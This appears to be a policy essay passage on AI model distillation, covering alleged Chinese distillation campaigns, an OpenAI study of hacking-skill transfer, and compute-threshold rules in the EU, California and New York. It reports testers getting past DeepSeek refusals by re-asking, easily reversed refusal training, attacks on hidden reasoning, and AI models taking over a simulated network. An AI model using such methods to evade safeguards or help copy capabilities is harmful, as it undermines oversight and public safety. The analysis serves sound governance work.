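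### Why copying doesn't put the follower ahead

Of Epoch AI's three routes, only inventing better methods gives a follower a real chance of overtaking the leaders. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for the teacher model, and the leaders keep improving while it waits. Even a follower that learned the leaders' methods on the day of release might need a three-month training run to use them. Distillation can shorten this delay but not remove it, because adding a skill to a finished model takes less time than such a training run but still takes some.

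Leaders can also keep their best models private or restrict them to selected customers. Even after distillation, a student model needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task, so the follower has to build practice environments and pay for the compute to train in them.

Copying could indirectly help a follower overtake the leader. A developer that has caught up by copying needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead than one that is a year behind, and it could spend the compute it saved on research. But the breakthrough would have to come from that research, and the larger companies can afford more of it.

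### The dispute over China's developers

American officials give distillation a much larger role. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

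Some of the advisory's details can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. According to Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry has denied the general charge. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. It also describes a campaign against OpenAI's models that OpenAI attributes mainly to people associated with Moonshot. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. Kimi K3 was already out by then, so that peak can't explain the model's abilities. Anthropic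 separately reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

The best-documented campaigns are the ones Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, which involved over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, cites an estimate that these exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1's supervised training used an estimated 6.4 billion, so even a third of the lower figure would be about eight times as much. But DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before that stage, so the exchanges could transform the last stages of a model's training while being tiny compared with its pretraining data.

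CNAS infers that distillation must be working, because competitive companies would not otherwise put so much effort into it. MiniMax, for example, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good evidence that the companies value distillation, but it is not good evidence of how much their progress depends on it.

Researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, to measure that share. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base models nor the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing American and Chinese models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on software engineering than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they concentrated on the skills that earn money.

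In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) concludes that distillation helps Chinese developers somewhat but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they are so close behind. She names their own innovations, stolen research and breaches of computer security as other factors. Her view fits the public evidence better than the agencies' view, because distillation supplies training data but a developer still needs chips, methods and a capable base model. The agencies may have secret evidence that would change this assessment.

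### OpenAI's experiment on hacking skill

OpenAI has studied how much more hacking skill a student model learns from a reasoning model if it sees the intermediate steps the reasoning model uses to work through a problem. OpenAI hides these steps from customers and replaces them with summaries.

The researchers trained two copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work. One copy received what a customer normally sees, which OpenAI lists as final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. The other received the exact reasoning. The training tasks involved programming and defensive security, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study.

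After supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on tests of hacking skill. The researchers then trained both students further by reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact reasoning led only at the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this compute was used to run the finished student, not to train it.

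Practice can therefore make up for much of what a distiller loses by not seeing the hidden reasoning, at least when the student has to work with little compute. An attacker might well use more compute for a long intrusion, and seeing the exact reasoning could then be an advantage again. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skill. It reports that a test attack on this reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

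The comparison doesn't measure the full effect of distillation, because both students had a teacher. Training a third student with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher would show how much the visible answers contributed. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in protecting its models' reasoning, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment.

### Why safeguards need not pass to the student

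The filters and account checks around a closed model run on its developer's servers, so a student model trained on its answers doesn't acquire them. The student could learn to refuse from refusals in the training data, but a distiller has little reason to keep those.

The student's developer could add new safeguards, but if it releases the parameters, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. AISI notes that people who have the parameters can often reverse refusal training easily. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress, the head of the Frontier Model Forum warns that open release of such students would let malicious actors of all kinds use their capabilities (Meserole, 2026).

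Tests of open models support the concern about weak safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. These results don't show that distillation removed any safeguards, since a developer that had never distilled a model could also leave them out.

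The teacher's safeguards can still affect the student by keeping some material out of its training data. The Decoder suggests this is one reason Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and little about taking over a browser. If this explanation is right, a student might refuse no requests but still lack the most dangerous skill. However, Moonshot's own priorities could also explain the scores. Harmless answers might also teach skills useful for attacks, and OpenAI designed its experiment around that possibility. Blocking harmful answers may slow the spread of a hazardous skill without stopping it.

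### The time to prepare

A first crossing is itself a warning that the capability will spread, and distillation shortens Toner's adaptation buffer, the time left to build defences.

A recent case shows how little time there can be. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received only the goal and devised their own techniques.

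OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If AISI's lag of four to seven months held for this skill, an open model would have it between January and April 2027, one to four months after the announcement. Kimi K3's difficulty with advanced exploits suggests the spread could take longer. AISI also cautions that its lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody was on duty to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended.

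Whether a defender finishes in time depends on when the work starts and how long it takes. Let n be the number of months between the first crossing and the start of the work, d the duration of the work, and L the lag. The defender is exposed for

$$E = \max(0,\; n + d - L)$$

months. Suppose a group of 40 hospitals hears of a first crossing and starts work two months later. The table compares three invented tasks under a 12-month lag and a 5-month lag.

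| Task | Duration | Finished, counted from the first crossing | Exposure with a 12-month lag | Exposure with a 5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install overdue security updates | 1 month | Month 3 | None | None |
| Divide each hospital's network into separately protected parts | 8 months | Month 10 | None | 5 months |
| Replace equipment that can't take updates | 18 months | Month 20 | 8 months | 15 months |

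The shorter lag affects the second task most. With a 12-month lag, the group finishes protecting the networks of all 40 hospitals with two months to spare. With a five-month lag, working at five hospitals a month, it has protected only 15 when attackers get the capability. Replacing the old equipment takes longer than either lag, but the shorter one adds seven months of exposure.

The table makes updates look safe only because it treats them as a single job. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once such a capability has spread, each new fix starts another race between attackers and defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos,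 a critic of open release, as saying that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

Defenders can recover some time by using the strongest models first, or by starting earlier. To finish dividing all its networks before a 5-month lag ends, the hospital group would have to start three months before the first crossing. It would then have to rely on a forecast, so a shorter lag makes advance warning of the first crossing more valuable.

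Meserole argues that such forecasts are possible. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within roughly a year. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93 percent. A hospital would still need to know what such a score means for an attack on its network.

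## What compute thresholds catch and miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers must assess their models for serious risks and report to a regulator. A compute threshold like this can be used to make sure that somebody examines the first system with a dangerous capability, to control everyone who has the capability later, or both.

Regulators can examine the first dangerous system only if their threshold is below the compute used to train it. Controlling every later developer of the same capability requires a threshold below the least compute that can produce it, and distillation keeps lowering that minimum.

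The invented $640 million system and the $10 million student distilled from it can show how each law works. Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generating answers for the student took another 10²⁴, and training the student took 3 × 10²⁴. The student's lineage compute is then about 3.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a hundred times what its own training took.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

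Developers count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data written by an AI model). If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But developers needn't count the compute behind publicly available synthetic data, because that data may look the same as other public data. They also don't count the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation.

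The European figure therefore falls between own-run compute and lineage compute. For the hypothetical student it is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. The teacher would have to generate seven times as many answers for the student to reach the threshold. The rule has more effect when a developer repeatedly amplifies a model and trains a copy on the results, because generating the discarded attempts can take far more compute than the training. An outsider who bought a closed model's answers would have to estimate the compute used to generate them, and the Commission wants totals accurate to within 30 percent.

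Many distillers start from a small model that someone else trained. The Commission generally treats them as responsible for the new model only if their changes used more than a third of the original training compute. The distilled version of Qwen3-8B in Lenovo's comparison used about 0.002 percent, so its makers would have no duties under this test. If a company distils its own model, its duties for the teacher might also cover the student, though the guidelines leave this unclear. The Commission treats a company's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends.

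Under the Act, a model can also enter the class without passing the threshold if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A student that caught up with the frontier could therefore qualify. But the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. If a student acquired a skill in 2028 that the leading models had in 2026, it might not qualify, although the skill would be just as dangerous.

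### California, and the clause New York dropped

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require advanced developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and provide ways to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the New York governor's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53.

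Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed a provision on distillation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with the New York bill as it stood in 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, or one that its developer made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" with compute that cost more than $5 million.

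The version of New York's RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 drops the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the 2025 text and defines a frontier model only as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The text does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. The governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A guide in the National Law Review describes the distillation clause as part of the Act, so readers may want to check which version a guide covers.

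The clause would have covered fewer students than its wording suggests. The hypothetical $10 million student would have counted as a frontier model, but the bill's main duties applied to large developers, meaning those that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A small company with one $10 million student would not have qualified, so the clause would mainly have covered students that large developers made themselves. The $5 million minimum would also have excluded students that cost less than that to train.

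| Rule | What brings a model into scope | The invented teacher | The invented student |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, including private synthetic data, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | In scope | Below the threshold, but the Commission could designate it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | In scope | Out of scope |
| New York's 2025 bill | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million, or distillation from a frontier model for more than $5 million | In scope | In scope, but a small developer would escape the main duties |
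| New York's law from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | In scope | Out of scope |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can also miss a frontier teacher model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to trigger the European presumption but below the threshold in both American laws.

### A teacher that stays inside the company

The developer of the first dangerous system may never release it. New York's law covers this case because it applies once a developer starts training a frontier model, whether or not it plans a release. A large developer must explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally and how it secures unreleased parameters. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the public gets a report only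 when the developer makes the model available to others.

California's law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The law therefore also covers an unreleased teacher model.

The position in the EU is less certain. Developers should estimate a model's compute before its main training run begins and, if they expect it to pass the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the duty to notify applies during development. But the Act's duties apply to "providers", who place a model on the European market. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for other people. A teacher that generates training data for a commercial student might meet that test, but the guidelines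 don't discuss this case. A company that never intended to release its teacher could argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission.

### Three objections to thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds in their current form are likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also often outperform larger, older ones. Distilled students are one example, but they arrive after their teachers. The difficulty of predicting abilities is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to examine the first dangerous system, because the threshold might be higher than the compute used to train that system.

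Ord objects that a training threshold ignores the compute people use to run a model. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it could use 10,000 times as much compute per task. He thinks OpenAI's deep research tool may have outperformed a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically staying below that threshold. The main limit he sees is that many methods of using extra compute stop improving results after a certain point, though developers are quickly finding better ones.

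Distillation makes this problem worse, because a student that has learned to reason from its teacher can benefit from long answers even if its own training took little compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700 times the usual compute per task to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner of a larger model can also give it more compute per task, so the larger model would normally reach a new capability first.

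Ord considers counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold, but the total would then depend on what each user did with the model. He also suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy use of compute. That threshold would cover the hypothetical student model, along with many harmless reasoning models. Regulators would also have to decide which kinds of training qualified.

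In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a stricter use of thresholds, in which governments ban training runs above a set size and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. The ban works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and every model that someone can train below the threshold remains harmless. Harmless here also means that the model, even after modification, cannot substantially help anyone build a dangerous one.

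A small student with a dangerous skill would break the second condition. But such a student could not exist without a dangerous teacher, so distillation threatens the ban only once somebody has trained one. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous teacher existed, governments would therefore have to monitor small clusters as well.

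Better training methods could also defeat the ban, even without a teacher model to distil. Barnett cites yearly reductions in the compute needed ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous capability now takes ten times the permitted compute, it would come within the limit after about two years at the lowest rate and seven months at the highest. Seven months is probably too short, because the 60-fold figure includes gains from distillation, and nobody could distil a dangerous teacher if the ban had kept it from being built.

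### A first filter for the frontier

Supporters of thresholds can accept much of this criticism. Ord cites Heim and Koessler (2024) for the view that a threshold lets regulators single out the few systems that might be dangerous and leave most models alone. Exceeding the threshold is then a reason to test a model, and the tests determine how dangerous it is. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

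The European presumption can be corrected in both directions. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it. But the developer can't remove a model from the class by citing its safeguards.

A compute threshold should catch the first dangerous system if it is low enough and the tests are good, because distillation experiments give little reason to expect a student model to become dangerous before any large model does. Thresholds are a poor way to control later users, whose student models can be trained with far less compute than any threshold that exempts most models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to check reported compute or detect attempts to get around a threshold.

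### Counting the teacher's compute

Regulators could apply the threshold to lineage compute. The invented student would then count as about 3.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fall under both American laws and the European presumption. So would every other student of the same teacher, including one that only sorts customers' emails. If the teacher's owner distilled 50 small models from it, regulators would have 51 models to review instead of one, even if none of the students could do anything the teacher couldn't.

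Many developers also couldn't calculate lineage compute, because their teacher models are closed or their web data contains text from models they can't identify. A minimum cost like New York's $5 million would reduce the number of reviews, but it would exempt the student models that criminals could most easily afford to make. Lineage compute is more useful as something developers disclose to forecasters than as a trigger for legal duties.

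### Tests triggered by capability

A regulator could instead require a full examination of any model that scores high enough on a screening test, whatever its training compute. This could find dangerous students as capabilities spread, and could also give warning when a small model acquires a dangerous skill before any large one does. Barnett recommends that governments track capabilities through mandatory reporting, with outside audits and resident inspectors as further options.

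Screening for hacking skill can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, ten attempts by each of 100 student models would cost $46,000, plus the cost of staff and of building the network. Screening for biology skill would cost more if it required specialists or trials with novices.

A screening test gives less notice than a compute threshold because it can't be run until the model exists. Barnett also warns that standard tests often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. A small developer may have neither the expertise nor the motive to run the tests. If it has already published the model's parameters, it can't withdraw them after a worrying result.

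### Duties on the teacher's developer

A law could require the few companies that own the frontier models used as teachers in distillation to vet customers who buy very large numbers of answers, restrict access to the models' written reasoning, and test for dangerous skills before releasing parameters. New York's law already requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased parameters and how they review risk assessments before deployment, but it doesn't specifically require them to prevent distillation.

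Such duties would also burden honest customers. Researchers who need many outputs would face checks, and people who verify a model's answers by reading its reasoning would see less of that reasoning. Leading companies would also gain a legal reason to shut out competitors. The protection would last only until some developer released an equally capable open-weight model, which distillers could then use as their teacher. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Open models are only months behind on hacking tests, so these duties might delay the spread of a skill by months but are unlikely to stop it.

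### Rules for companies instead of models

Another approach is to regulate everything a large AI company develops, no matter which of its models pass a compute threshold. This would cover private teacher models, their student models, and any repeated cycle of amplification and distillation between them.

New York and California rely only partly on compute thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's test of $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must still have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the revenue test narrows the law without extending it to small models.

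The change also weakens oversight of some frontier developers. Suppose a start-up with wealthy investors and almost no revenue trained the hypothetical $640 million teacher model. Under New York's final law, it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when it deployed the model. It would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk or send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The 2025 bill would have treated it as a large developer because it had spent over $100 million on compute.

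A rule based on a company's spending on compute would be better than a revenue test at finding the first dangerous system. But it would require regulators to supervise many harmless projects inside the largest companies, and it would miss a ten-person group that distils an open model.

### Defences built during the lag

Defences such as better-protected hospital networks work whichever model an attacker uses, so governments don't have to find every student model. But defenders have to pay for them even if no attack comes, some of the work takes longer than the lag, and the defences may do little against a system that people can't control.

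A compute threshold could give defenders an earlier start. A notification to the European Commission at the start of a long training run could come three months before the first crossing, which would be enough time for the hospitals in the earlier example. But the notification need only contain the developer's compute estimate and an explanation of how it was made, so a hospital could not learn from it what to protect.

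Confidentiality is another obstacle. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and New York exempts summaries of internal risk from its public records law, though the state office can share them with other government bodies. For an early notice to help the hospitals, regulators would need forecasts of the teacher model's skills, then test results as training progressed. They would also need permission to tell hospitals which weaknesses to fix, and a way to do so without helping attackers.
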